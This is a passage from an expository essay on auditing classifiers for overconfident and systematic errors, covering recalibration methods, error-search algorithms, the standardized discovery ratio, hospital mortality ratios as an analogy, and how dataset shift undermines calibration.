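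Even with a thousand validation items, all at 99% confidence, a calibrated classifier will make only about ten errors. A count of ten is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8% (a 95% interval), so the estimate may be off by nearly a factor of two. If an auditor finds 1.8 times as many errors as 99% confidence implies, the excess may therefore be due only to chance in the validation sample.

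Fitting each class separately makes this worse. Five errors among 500 "cat" predictions are compatible with true error rates from 0.3% to 2.3%. Estimating a 1% error rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 errors, which requires about 9,600 labeled items at that confidence score. Few validation sets are that large, and most items in them have lower scores.

Temperature scaling compensates for the shortage by using errors at lower confidences to predict the error rate at the highest ones. This makes the estimate steadier, but only works well if the formula has the right shape. In the table, a larger validation set wouldn't help, because T would settle at 1.34, giving a corrected confidence of 0.969 instead of 0.95. Isotonic regression would reach 0.95 with enough data, but with a small set its estimate could be much too high or too low. With a few hundred labels, a single temperature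 is usually the better choice, provided the auditor also compares implied and actual errors at high confidence.

### Reusing and checking the validation data

Developers often use validation data to decide when to stop training, and Guo and colleagues say the same data can serve for recalibration. Bennette and colleagues did this for two of their three classifiers. However, the developer may keep a version that did best on those data partly by luck. That version makes fewer errors on the validation data than it would on new data, so the fitted T is too low and the audited pool shows a small excess of errors everywhere.

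Choosing the best version on the validation pictures probably overstates accuracy only slightly. The cats-and-dogs classifier had at most 1,250 validation pictures and an accuracy of 81%, which gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Choosing the best of 25 equally good, independent versions would overstate accuracy by about two points, but successive versions from one training run are similar to each other, so the overstatement would be smaller. The classifier's accuracy on the test pictures was also 81%.

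The shoe classifier is more worrying. It was right on 98% of the validation pictures but only 94% of the test pictures, so errors were three times as common in the test set. Reusing the validation pictures can't explain the gap, because Bennette and colleagues trained this classifier for a fixed 75 passes through the data. Chance can't explain it either, with about 2,500 validation pictures. They attribute the classifier's errors to overfitting, but they split the pictures at random, so overfitting should have lowered both figures. A temperature fitted to data with 2% errors is likely to be too low for data with 6%, whatever caused the difference. Miscalibration may therefore still account for part of any excess among the shoes.

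When training stops also affects how overconfident the raw scores are. In a small network that Wenger and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, calibration error began to rise after 20 passes through the data, while accuracy kept improving. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) recommends comparing versions of the model by their validation loss after temperature scaling, which can favour a later version with a worse raw loss. An auditor who receives such a classifier without its temperature may find it badly overconfident, even though its developer had planned to correct the scores.

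The best protection is to set aside part of the validation data, fit the map on the rest, and compare the errors it implies with the actual errors on the part set aside. The comparison should cover the class and confidence range that the auditor will search. Wide bins can hide a fault, and narrow ones are noisy. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) avoids bins by using the Kuiper statistic. To compute it, the auditor sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, divides by the number of predictions, and takes the difference between the highest and lowest values. This is the largest net miscalibration over any stretch of scores, as a share of all predictions.

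In the example with two scores, suppose the auditor sets aside 500 items, half at each score, and applies the temperature of 1.34. The remaining fault contributes 0.031 to the statistic. A perfectly calibrated classifier would average about 0.024 from noise alone, so the check could easily miss the fault, even though it leaves 1.6 times as many errors at the higher score as the recalibrated score implies. With 5,000 items, noise would contribute only about 0.008, and the fault would be easy to detect.

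### Which predictions still count as confident

Recalibration also changes which predictions lie above a fixed threshold. At T = 1.306, a confidence of 0.69 becomes 0.65, so a search above 0.65 now misses predictions whose original confidence was between 0.65 and 0.69. The number of errors above the threshold falls, although the classifier makes the same mistakes as before.

A higher threshold can hide the problem altogether. Suppose the auditor searches only predictions at 0.95 and above. Recalibration lowers all 1,000 predictions in the earlier example from 0.95 to 0.905, so the search excludes them all and misses the 50 errors on light-coloured animals. The auditor might wrongly conclude that recalibration had solved the problem.

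To see what recalibration explains, the auditor should choose the set by the original scores and recompute only the implied number of errors. Applying the threshold to the corrected scores instead shows which errors people would still trust after the correction.

### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if prompted for a label. Its confidence can be the probability it assigns to the label's token (a word or part of a word), or a number it writes when asked how sure it is. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses token probabilities to study models that check chatbot conversations for harmful content. It takes the logits of the two label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and converts them into two probabilities that add up to one.

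A recalibration map fitted to token probability can't correct stated confidence, or vice versa, because the two can differ widely. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that either can be well calibrated while the other is not. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's internal activations accounted for 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explained.

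Recent comparisons don't settle whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested Qwen3-32B on four datasets. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.235, against 0.283 for token probability, and was slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

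Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the comparison depends on the prompt used when reading token probabilities. They kept the answers from five models on four question-answering datasets fixed and changed only the text before each answer. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The change reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. These were mostly short factual questions, not classification tasks, but a label's token probability also depends on the preceding text. An auditor should therefore examine whichever number the decision rule uses, and read it with the same prompt on the validation data and the audited pool. If a service doesn't return token probabilities, the auditor has to use stated confidence or the share of repeated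 answers that agree.

Stated confidence is also coarse. On film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values, and more than half of the reviews got exactly 95%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that with so few values, isotonic regression becomes a lookup table. More than half of the reviews then share one corrected score, and that large group can still contain systematic errors. The coarse scale also limits the choice of threshold. To reach 98% accuracy, Merdjanovska and colleagues had to set aside 39.7% of the reviews, because the next lower threshold, which set aside 23.6%, gave only 97.9%. They then averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced at least 630 different values on each dataset, and 98% accuracy required setting aside only 28.1% of the reviews.

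Recalibration helps language models on average, but no method is reliably best. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports results for models trained by reinforcement learning and tested on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts. Isotonic regression left one model with a calibration error of 1.6%, compared with 9.6% for Platt scaling, but it left another with 11.0%, compared with 4.9% for Platt scaling.

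Recalibration can also reduce the average error while making some outputs worse. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression to twelve language models on four datasets. Both methods reduced the overall calibration error, but they often made confidence less accurate on the kinds of input where it had been accurate, as with the large group in the example of 1,000 predictions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), isotonic regression brought three models' ratings of emotion in text closer to people's ratings on average, but the ratings improved for only 62 to 64% of individual texts.

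Language models can also favour one class. When Liu and colleagues gave models a blank message, WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while one version of Aegis-Guard assigned it 29.4%. A single temperature cannot remove this preference. Liu and colleagues tried dividing each class probability by its value on the blank message, a correction that needs no labels. This reduced the average calibration error on users' messages from 22.9% to 20.0% for Llama-Guard2, but raised it from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard. A blank message is harmless, so a high probability of "safe" may be correct. An auditor with labelled validation data can estimate the preference directly by comparing confidence with accuracy separately for "safe" and "unsafe" predictions.

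## Searching for errors and counting them against expectation

Even with recalibrated confidences, an auditor has to choose which predictions a person should label. Four published search algorithms do this. Each takes the predictions of one class, usually those with a confidence above 0.65, and picks items to label until the budget runs out. None needs the classifier's training data. They differ in what counts as a good find, which determines the confidence levels they search.

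### A bandit over groups of similar predictions

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that gaps in the training data produce errors that cluster among similar inputs. Their algorithm therefore begins by sorting the predictions into groups. A pattern-mining program generates short descriptions, such as a few words in a review or a few patches in a picture. The algorithm selects descriptions one at a time until every prediction has a group. It favours descriptions that cover many ungrouped predictions and that group similar inputs with similar confidence.

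The algorithm then treats the groups as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler who must divide a limited number of coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. It labels one item from each group, and after that it draws from whichever group has the highest value of

average reward + √(2 log N / Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of labels from group i and N is the number from all groups. The square root is large for a group with few labels, so the search keeps returning to groups about which it has little information. As labels accumulate, the average reward matters more.

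A group, unlike a slot machine, has a limited number of draws. Each error found leaves fewer to find, so old results become a poor guide to the next draw. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore give old labels less weight as the group empties. If a group had 19 unlabelled pictures just after a draw and has 9 now, that draw counts as 9/19 of a new one, both in the average reward and in Nᵢ and N. In the cats-and-dogs test, the search stopped drawing from the white chihuahuas only when none were left.

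This procedure can beat random draws only if some groups contain more errors than others. To check, Lakkaraju and colleagues measured the entropy of the errors' distribution over the groups, which is low when a few groups hold most of the errors. The entropy was 32 to 37% lower than when they shuffled the same predictions into groups of the same sizes. This doesn't establish that the errors were systematic, because the groups also differ in confidence. Errors would be concentrated in the low-confidence groups even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated and had no particular weakness.

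The bandit's reward has a similar problem, because it counts errors without comparing them to the number expected from the classifier's confidence. Suppose one group has a confidence of 0.68 and an error rate of 32%, exactly as expected. Another has a confidence of 0.95 and an error rate of 20%, four times the expected 5%. The bandit will use most of its labels on the first group, even though the confidence there already accounts for the errors.

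### Rewards for coverage and for confidence

Bansal and Weld want the discovered errors to represent as much of the pool as possible. If S is the set of errors found so far, their reward is

Σ s(x) · max sim(x, e)

The sum runs over every prediction x in the pool, and the maximum selects the error e in S that is most similar to x. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two inputs grows. A new error very close to a known one adds almost nothing to the sum, because the predictions around it already have a similar error in S.

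At each step, the search multiplies a prediction's estimated probability of being wrong by the reward it would add if it were wrong, and labels the prediction with the highest product. The estimate starts from the classifier's confidence and changes as labels come in from the same cluster of inputs:

estimated error rate = (λ · initial estimate + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels in the cluster)

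The constant λ sets how many labels the initial estimate counts as. With λ = 10 and an initial estimate of 10%, three errors among five labels raise the estimate to 4/15, or 27%.

Bansal and Weld compared their search with an algorithm that is given the location of every error in advance. Their search earned between 48% and 74% of that algorithm's reward, depending on the dataset. It also earned 24 to 46% more than the bandit, but that comparison favours their search because the bandit optimises a different reward.

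Maurer and Bennette object that s(x) in this formula is the confidence of the predictions near an error, not of the error itself. A mistake made with 0.66 confidence can receive a large reward if the predictions around it are confident.

Their own reward depends on the confidence of the error. They borrow it from facility location, the problem of where to build warehouses so that no customer is far from one:

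Σ log(1 / (1 − s(e))) − average distance from a prediction to the nearest error found

The sum is over the errors found. If the classifier's confidence of s is accurate, an auditor needs 1/(1 − s) random draws, on average, to find one error at that confidence, which is about three draws at 0.65 and a hundred at 0.99. Taking the logarithm of this number keeps the search from using its whole budget on extremely rare errors.

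The search also estimates each prediction's error rate, using a logistic regression on the confidence and the features of the input that it refits after every label. Until it has found at least one error and one correct prediction, it uses 1 − s as the estimate.

Maurer and Bennette expect this design to lead the search to the predictions whose confidence is most overstated. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim. Leaving the distance term aside, the value of labelling a prediction is its estimated error rate multiplied by the logarithm:

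| Confidence | Implied error rate | Reward for an error | Value if the confidence is accurate | Error rate needed to match 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 1.05 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 1.61 | 0.32 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 3.00 | 0.15 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4.61 | 0.05 | 8% |

With no evidence of overconfidence, the search therefore starts close to the threshold, like a search for the least confident predictions. It moves to 0.95 only when the estimated error rate there exceeds 12%, about two and a half times the 5% that the confidence implies. Even if the error rate at 0.99 were five times the implied 1%, the search would still favour predictions at 0.65 whose confidence is accurate. In the conference version, Maurer and Bennette list slow learning on small budgets as a problem for future work, and starting near the threshold may contribute to it.

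### Ranking predictions by how easily they flip

Bennette and colleagues keep their search from favoring low-confidence predictions by comparing each prediction with others of equal confidence. They measure how much they have to alter a picture before the classifier changes its answer, then subtract an estimate of the usual amount at that level of confidence. They label the pictures that need the least alteration relative to that estimate.

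The reasoning is that a classifier sometimes relies on a fragile clue, such as a light colour, when a more robust clue in the same picture indicates the other class. In one of their examples, the classifier labelled a dog as a cat, apparently because of a light-coloured hand, although the dog's dark nose was visible. In such cases the confidence is high, but a slight change alters the answer.

This ranking's picks had about the same spread of confidence as random draws from the pool, so lower confidence cannot explain any extra errors. The ranking is also complete before anyone has labelled anything, so the search cannot concentrate on light dogs after finding a few, as the bandit would. This also prevents a chance early error from misdirecting the search.

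### The standardized discovery ratio

Searches that look in different places need a common measure. In 2018, Maurer and Bennette proposed the standardized discovery ratio (SDR), which divides the errors found among the labelled items by the number that their confidences imply:

SDR = errors found / Σ (1 − s)

An SDR of 1 means that errors turned up at the rate implied by the classifier's confidence. Suppose one search labels a hundred predictions with an average confidence of 0.68 and finds 33 errors, while another labels a hundred with an average confidence of 0.93 and finds 14. The expected counts are 32 and 7. The low-confidence search found more than twice as many errors, but its SDR is 33/32, or 1.03, while that of the high-confidence search is 14/7, or 2.

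The SDR depends on whether the auditor uses the original or the recalibrated confidences. For the light-coloured animals in the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, recalibration lowers it from 10 to 5.3, although the errors are the same. An SDR therefore means little unless the auditor states which confidences were used.

### The same ambiguity in hospitals

Maurer and Bennette adapted the SDR from the standardized mortality ratio, which divides the deaths in a hospital by the number that a statistical model predicts from the patients' ages, diagnoses and other risks. A ratio above 1 may mean that the hospital provides poor care or that the model underestimates how ill the patients were. Health services in several countries publish these ratios, but *Variations in hospital standardised mortality ratios (HSMR)* notes that it is still unclear how far they reflect the quality of care.

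Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, investigated one such case at two English hospitals under the same management. Their joint ratio, multiplied by 100 as is usual, had risen from 99 to 118 in a year, and the ratio at one of them, the Princess Royal, had risen from 105 to 130. The number of expected deaths had fallen, while the number of actual deaths had hardly changed.

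The remaining explanations were that the Princess Royal had admitted healthier patients and treated them worse, or that the model had underestimated their risk. The patients' average age and the share of emergencies had barely changed, and stays had grown longer, which does not suggest healthier patients. Staff had also been recording fewer diagnoses per patient, and the model uses those diagnoses to estimate risk. Mohammed and Stevens conclude that this drop in recorded diagnoses accounts for some of the rise, though they cannot say how much. The hospitals' own review of case notes found no significant problems with care.

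Their main advice is to examine the numerator and the denominator separately, which applies directly to the SDR. Suppose an auditor finds ten errors in each of two batches of a hundred predictions, but the SDR is 1 in the first batch and 2 in the second. The classifier is equally accurate on both, but its average confidence is 0.90 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so the auditor should ask why the confidence differs.

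The choice of risk model can also change the result. *Determinants of the calibration of SAPS II and SAPS 3 mortality scores* (Poncet, Perneger and colleagues, 2017) applied two risk scores to the same patients in 120 European intensive-care units. The mortality ratio was 0.75 with the older score and 0.91 with the newer one. The ratio also varied widely between kinds of patient. With the newer score, it was 0.94 for patients admitted with heart or circulation problems and 0.68 for those admitted only for observation. The ratios also varied more between units than they did when Poncet and colleagues reassigned patients to units at random.

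Like Bennette and colleagues, intensive-care researchers have recalibrated first. Moreno, Arias López and Finazzi (2026), in *The customization of general outcome prediction models*, hold that a model should be recalibrated after any significant change in its performance, before anyone uses it to compare units. They also want regular checks on whether the model fits different kinds of patient equally well. Recalibration alone may not be enough. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II*, a French study of 77,490 admissions, found that refitting the older score to French patients improved its calibration, but that the refitted score still fitted some kinds of patient poorly. An expanded model that added six facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had taken a drug overdose, fitted the different kinds well.

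Recalibration can also go too far. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* warns that units become hard to compare if each uses a model customised to its own location. A model fitted to a single hospital's deaths would count deaths caused by that hospital's poor care as expected. A Dutch study, *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, instead fits its correction to admissions from many units together, with terms for each year. In the same way, if an auditor fitted a recalibration map to the searched items, the SDR would come out close to 1 whatever the search found.

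### What an SDR above 1 proves

Unlike a hospital, which counts all its deaths, an auditor counts only the errors among the labelled items, so what the count can prove depends on how those items were chosen. Bennette and colleagues give a theorem for the simplest case, a large random sample. If the expected SDR of such a sample is above 1, the classifier's accuracy is lower than its confidence at some confidence level.

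They prove it by assuming the opposite, that c(s) is at least s at every confidence s. The expected number of errors is then no larger than the expected number implied by the confidences, so the ratio of the first to the second is at most 1.

That last step replaces the mean of a ratio with a ratio of means, and the two can differ. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions have a confidence of 0.70 and are right 70% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 94% of the time. For a sample of one prediction, the expected SDR is 0.30/0.30 = 1 if the confidence is 0.70 and 0.06/0.02 = 3 if it is 0.98, so the mean is 2. Dividing the expected number of errors, 0.18, by the expected number implied by the confidences, 0.16, gives only 1.1. The gap shrinks as the sample grows.

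A small change repairs the proof, so the theorem is true. Given the confidences in the sample, the denominator is a fixed number and the expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − c(s). If the classifier is not overconfident at any score, this sum cannot exceed the denominator. The expected SDR is therefore at most 1 for every possible set of confidences, and so at most 1 overall. The repaired proof doesn't need a large sample, and it also covers any search that chooses items by confidence alone, such as labeling the least confident predictions first.

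An SDR of 1 does not show that a classifier is well calibrated. Suppose a classifier makes 500 predictions at 0.80 confidence and is right on 84% of them, and 500 at 0.95 and is right on 91%. It makes 80 errors at 0.80, where its confidence implies 100, and 45 at 0.95, where its confidence implies 25. The actual and implied totals are both 125, so the SDR is 1, although errors at 0.95 are nearly twice as common as they should be.

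The theorem also doesn't extend to a search that looks at the inputs, as Bennette and colleagues acknowledge. They regard an SDR above 1 from a searched sample as a sign of overconfidence but not proof, because the items are almost certainly not independent random draws.

The proof fails for a targeted search of the 1,000 predictions. After recalibration, a random sample of them has an expected SDR of 1, but labelling only the light-coloured animals gives an SDR of 5.3. The higher SDR is not evidence that the classifier is poorly calibrated overall.

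For an auditor looking for systematic errors, this limitation is an advantage. The auditor can compare the searched items with a random sample from the audited pool that has the same spread of confidences. If the random items have an SDR near 1 and the searched items have one well above it, no correction based on the score alone can account for the difference, though chance still might, especially with few labels.

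### Four datasets without recalibration

In 2018, Maurer and Bennette tested their search on the four datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues had introduced. Two contain sentences about films, which a classifier labels subjective or objective in one dataset and positive or negative in the other. Each training set lacked a particular group of sentences. The third dataset contains product reviews, and its classifier was trained on electronics and tested on books. The fourth is the collection of cats and dogs, with no black cats in the training half.

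They compared the facility-location search with the coverage search, the bandit and a search that labels the least confident predictions first. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 test items from each dataset and let each search label 100 items per sample.

On the two sets of film sentences, all four searches had similar SDRs. On the reviews and the pictures, the facility-location search usually had the highest SDR. Its median SDR on the pictures was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of each of the other two.

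We can rank the searches by these figures, but we cannot use them to separate miscalibration from systematic error, because Maurer and Bennette describe no recalibration step. Their classifiers were already overconfident, most of all just above the threshold of 0.65 on the film sentences and at higher confidences on the reviews and pictures. A search could therefore get a high SDR by labelling predictions from the range with the most overstated scores, without finding any kind of input that the classifier handled badly.

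The results fit this explanation. The facility-location search rewards confident errors more, and it came out ahead on the two datasets where high confidences were most overstated. On the subjective and objective sentences, labelling the least confident predictions scored higher than Maurer and Bennette's search, even on their own reward. They attribute this to overconfidence near the threshold, but their reward favours that range anyway unless the confident predictions are much less accurate than stated.

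A random sample with matching confidences would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but the four methods did not include random search. The study does support the narrower conclusion that the facility-location search can find overconfidence at high scores with fewer labels than the other methods, which was its purpose. The conference version uses "overconfidence" and "miscalibration" for the same thing and leaves recalibration to later work.

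### Three datasets with recalibration

Bennette and colleagues continued that work in 2020. They applied temperature scaling to three image classifiers before searching and added random search to the comparison. For each classifier, they ran every search 1,000 times on a random set of 2,000 predictions from one class, all with confidence above 0.65, using 50 labels per run. Ranking predictions by how easily they flip gave the highest average SDR on all three datasets.

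The result is clearest for the cats and dogs. After 20 labels, the ranking had found about four times as many errors as the confidences implied, and after 50 labels it had still found more than twice as many. The other searches, including random search, stayed at an SDR of about 1. If the average confidence were 0.85 (an invented figure), an SDR of 4 after 20 labels would mean finding 12 errors when the confidences implied 3.

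This excess seems to come from a difference between pictures that the classifier scores alike, since neither a general fault in the scores nor a change in the data explains it well. The classifier was right on 81% of both the validation and the test pictures, so nothing suggests that the temperature was wrong for the pictures under examination. Random search drew predictions of similar confidence and found no excess, so it served as a rough matched random sample, although Bennette and colleagues did not match the confidences by design.

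The fall from 4 to a little over 2 also shows roughly how small the problem was. If confidence was similar throughout the ranking, the last 30 labels must have turned up errors at roughly the implied rate, so nearly all the excess came from the first 20 pictures out of 2,000. A group that small would hardly show in a reliability diagram. Bennette and colleagues suggest starting a search with their ranking and then switching to a method that learns from the labels, which could look for more pictures like the early errors.

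The ranking uses no labels, so an audit can legitimately treat "pictures that flip unusually easily for their confidence" as a kind of input. A firm could send such pictures to a person without knowing what they have in common. To repair the classifier, it would also need a description such as "dogs with light fur", which the ranking does not supply.

The 1,000 runs are not fully independent. Bennette and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and drew every set of 2,000 from the same test pictures, so the same few dogs probably account for many of the errors across runs. The result is good evidence about that classifier, but weaker evidence that the ranking would work as well on another.

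In 2018, the coverage search's median SDR on the cats and dogs collection was about a third higher than the bandit's, as the published ratios of 1.2 and 1.6 imply. In 2020, after recalibration, both were close to 1 on the same collection. Some of the 2018 difference may therefore have come from miscalibration, although the classifiers were not identical. The facility-location search's advantage might also have disappeared, but Bennette and colleagues did not include that search.

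Counting errors would have reversed the ranking of the searches. The coverage search and the search for the least confident predictions found the most errors because they labelled predictions that were more likely to be wrong. Bennette and colleagues report that all the searches spread about equally over the pool, and they take this as a sign that the bandit does not get stuck among near-duplicates, as Bansal and Weld had feared it would. But their measure of spread uses the distance to the nearest labelled picture, whether or not the classifier got that picture wrong, so a search could label a wide variety of pictures and still find all its errors in one small part of the pool.

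The shoe pictures are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. In the results section, the other searches have an SDR near 1 on this dataset. According to the discussion, the bandit found errors at the implied rate except on the shoes, where it reports a lot of overconfidence. The discussion may name the wrong dataset, since the results section describes the face pictures that way. But some remaining overconfidence is plausible, because this classifier was less accurate on the test pictures than on the validation pictures. Until someone reruns the experiment, the shoe pictures are poor evidence for either explanation.

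On the face pictures, even random search found more errors than the classifier's confidences predicted. Bennette and colleagues trained a classifier to label faces as male or female from colour photographs, then tested it on photographs converted to greyscale. Accuracy fell from 98% on the validation pictures to 81% on the test pictures. Random search had an SDR of nearly 2 because a temperature fitted to colour photographs left the confidences too high for grey ones. The ranking by ease of flipping had an even higher SDR, so it probably found faces on which the classifier was more overconfident than usual. But an auditor who saw only the ranking's SDR would credit the search with errors that random draws would also have found.

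## When the audited data differ from the validation data

A recalibration map can fit the validation data perfectly and still leave confidence too high in the audited pool, as happened with the greyscale faces. The map sets each confidence to the accuracy c(s) on the validation data. In the pool, c(s) may be lower because the classifier is less accurate on individual inputs, or only because the mix of inputs has changed.

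In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, the recalibrated confidence of 0.905 is correct if a tenth of the animals are light-coloured. If light-coloured animals make up three tenths of the audited pool instead, overall accuracy falls to 81.5%, even though the classifier is still right on 95% of the other animals and 50% of the light-coloured ones. A random sample of 1,000 predictions would then contain about 185 errors instead of the 95 implied by the recalibrated confidence, which gives an SDR of 1.9.

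Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use the term covariate shift for a change in the mix of inputs that leaves the probability of each label for a given input the same. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, describes it as fairly benign in principle because it doesn't require changing the classifier. That holds if the classifier gives every input its true probability. A classifier with a grouping loss doesn't, so a new mix of inputs can make its scores wrong on average.

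In this example, the excess comes from a weakness on one kind of animal. Other changes in the data can produce an excess even if the classifier handles every kind of input equally well.

### Every input changes

Cloud can affect every satellite image in a pool, much as greyscale conversion affected every face. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.400 for classifiers pretrained on satellite data when cloud was added to the images at the third level of severity. With a temperature fitted on clear images, the error was 0.403. Clear images don't show how much accuracy a classifier loses under cloud, so a temperature fitted on them can't allow for the loss.

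Developers can make the scores more cautious in advance, but this can worsen calibration on unchanged data. One alternative output layer in *Beyond Accuracy* roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off with 420 models on eight tasks, where the changes included new mammography scanners and new ways of staining tissue. They added pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data. For single models, this improved calibration on the changed data but often worsened it on the original data.

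A more cautious map also lowers the SDR of any search, since lower confidences imply more errors. An auditor who uses one may see an excess disappear without learning what caused it. The right amount of caution depends on the classifier's accuracy in the audited pool, which the auditor can't know without labels from that pool.

### The class proportions change

Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a diagnostic model trained before a pandemic and used during it. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but many more patients have it.

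Suppose half the validation pictures show cats, but only a fifth of the pictures in the audited pool do. With m for the old share of cats and m′ for the new one, the correction that Tasche gives for label shift amounts to

new odds of "cat" = old odds × [m′ / (1 − m′)] / [m / (1 − m)]

A correctly recalibrated confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. For a "cat" prediction, the new proportions divide those odds by four, to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 0.826. An auditor who labels a hundred such predictions should expect 17 errors instead of five, although each cat and each dog is as easy to classify as before. "Dog" predictions at 0.95 become more reliable, with about one error in a hundred. A search restricted to "cat" predictions would have an SDR of 3.5 without finding a kind of picture that the classifier handles badly.

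*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that, under label shift, the best recalibration applies the original map first and then a correction for the new proportions. The auditor can often estimate those proportions without labels. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the validation cats and 10% of the validation dogs as "cat". If it labels 26% of the audited pool as "cat", then the proportion of cats in the pool, m′, satisfies 0.9m′ + 0.1(1 − m′) = 0.26, so m′ is 20%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes a more refined method for estimating the proportions.

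These estimates depend on the assumption that only the class shares changed. Tasche points out that the new share of a class doesn't determine the new probabilities, because many corrections produce the same share. Banks face this problem when they have an estimate of how many borrowers will default but don't yet know which ones.

In the picture example, the choice of correction can change the audit's result. Suppose the classifier gives every picture a "cat" probability of either 0.95 or 0.05, and 23% of the audited pool has the higher one, as label shift would imply. The label-shift correction changes 0.95 to 0.826 and 0.05 to 0.013, which brings the average to 20%. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.778 also brings the average to 20%, but changes 0.95 to 0.739. Among 100 confident "cat" predictions, the auditor should therefore expect about 17 errors under the label-shift correction and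 26 under the multiplication. If the auditor finds 26, the SDR is 1.5 under the first correction and 1 under the second, and the auditor cannot tell from the unlabelled pictures which correction is right.

*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) estimates how badly calibrated a classifier is on new data by giving more weight to validation items from classes that have become more common. This works for label shift, but it would miss the effect of cloud. If the class proportions hadn't changed, the correct weights would all be 1, and the method would return the calibration error for clear images.

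### New kinds of input inside known classes

Reweighting can give rare kinds of input more weight, but it cannot add kinds that are missing from the validation data. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) trained a classifier on pictures of 20 dog breeds and nine cat breeds, then tested it on eight other breeds. Its error rate was 1.6% on the familiar breeds and 9.5% on the new ones. A temperature fitted on the familiar breeds reduced calibration error on those breeds from 1.0% to 0.4%, but left it at 6.0% on the new breeds, down from 7.8%.

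Li and Hoiem also trained a classifier to label faces as male or female, using only people aged 18 to 59. When it was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about people outside that age range as about people within it. But a difference between two datasets doesn't always matter. When they trained on one collection of Flickr photographs and tested on a similar one that another team had gathered, the calibration error was 1.0%, compared with 0.5% on the original.

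Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied this problem on a larger scale. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", using only some of the subtypes in each category. They then tested the networks on new pictures of those subtypes and on subtypes missing from the training data, all of which belonged to the known categories. The study covers five network architectures and four families of datasets, including one of plants and animals in which each subtype is a species.

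In all 22 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy fell more than confidence did. Accuracy on the new subtypes was 7 to 40 percentage points lower, while average confidence was only 2 to 16 points lower. These are the results for one network, ResNet-50, in percent:

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar → new | Confidence, familiar → new | Calibration error on new subtypes, before → after temperature scaling |
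|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 21.7 → 17.8 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 27.6 → 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 26.5 → 18.7 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 19.3 → 8.3 |

Su and colleagues fitted the temperatures on held-out pictures of familiar subtypes, as an auditor with ordinary validation data would. On the familiar subtypes of ImageNet-25, this reduced the calibration error from 2.5% to 1.4%, so a check on the validation data would have reassured the auditor. On the new subtypes, the network remained overconfident at every level of confidence. Its average confidence was about 78.5%, which implies 21.5 errors per hundred predictions, but it made 39.3. Even after recalibration, a random sample of these pictures would therefore have an SDR of about 1.8.

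The same loss of accuracy can reduce confidence by different amounts, depending on its cause. Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the familiar pictures, adjusting the severity until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the new subtypes. Across the four datasets in the table, corruption reduced average confidence by 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 points for new subtypes. An auditor can easily compare average confidence in the pool with that in the validation data, and a sharp fall is a useful warning. A small fall is only weak evidence that accuracy has held up, because new subtypes can greatly reduce accuracy while barely changing confidence.

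Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature directly on the new subtypes, using their labels. It was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the familiar subtypes, and it reduced the calibration error on the new ones to between 2% and 5%. But applying it to all the pictures raised the error on familiar subtypes to about 10%. Applying it only to new subtypes requires knowing which pictures show them, and the scores don't distinguish them well. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar pictures flagged at most 16% of the new ones.

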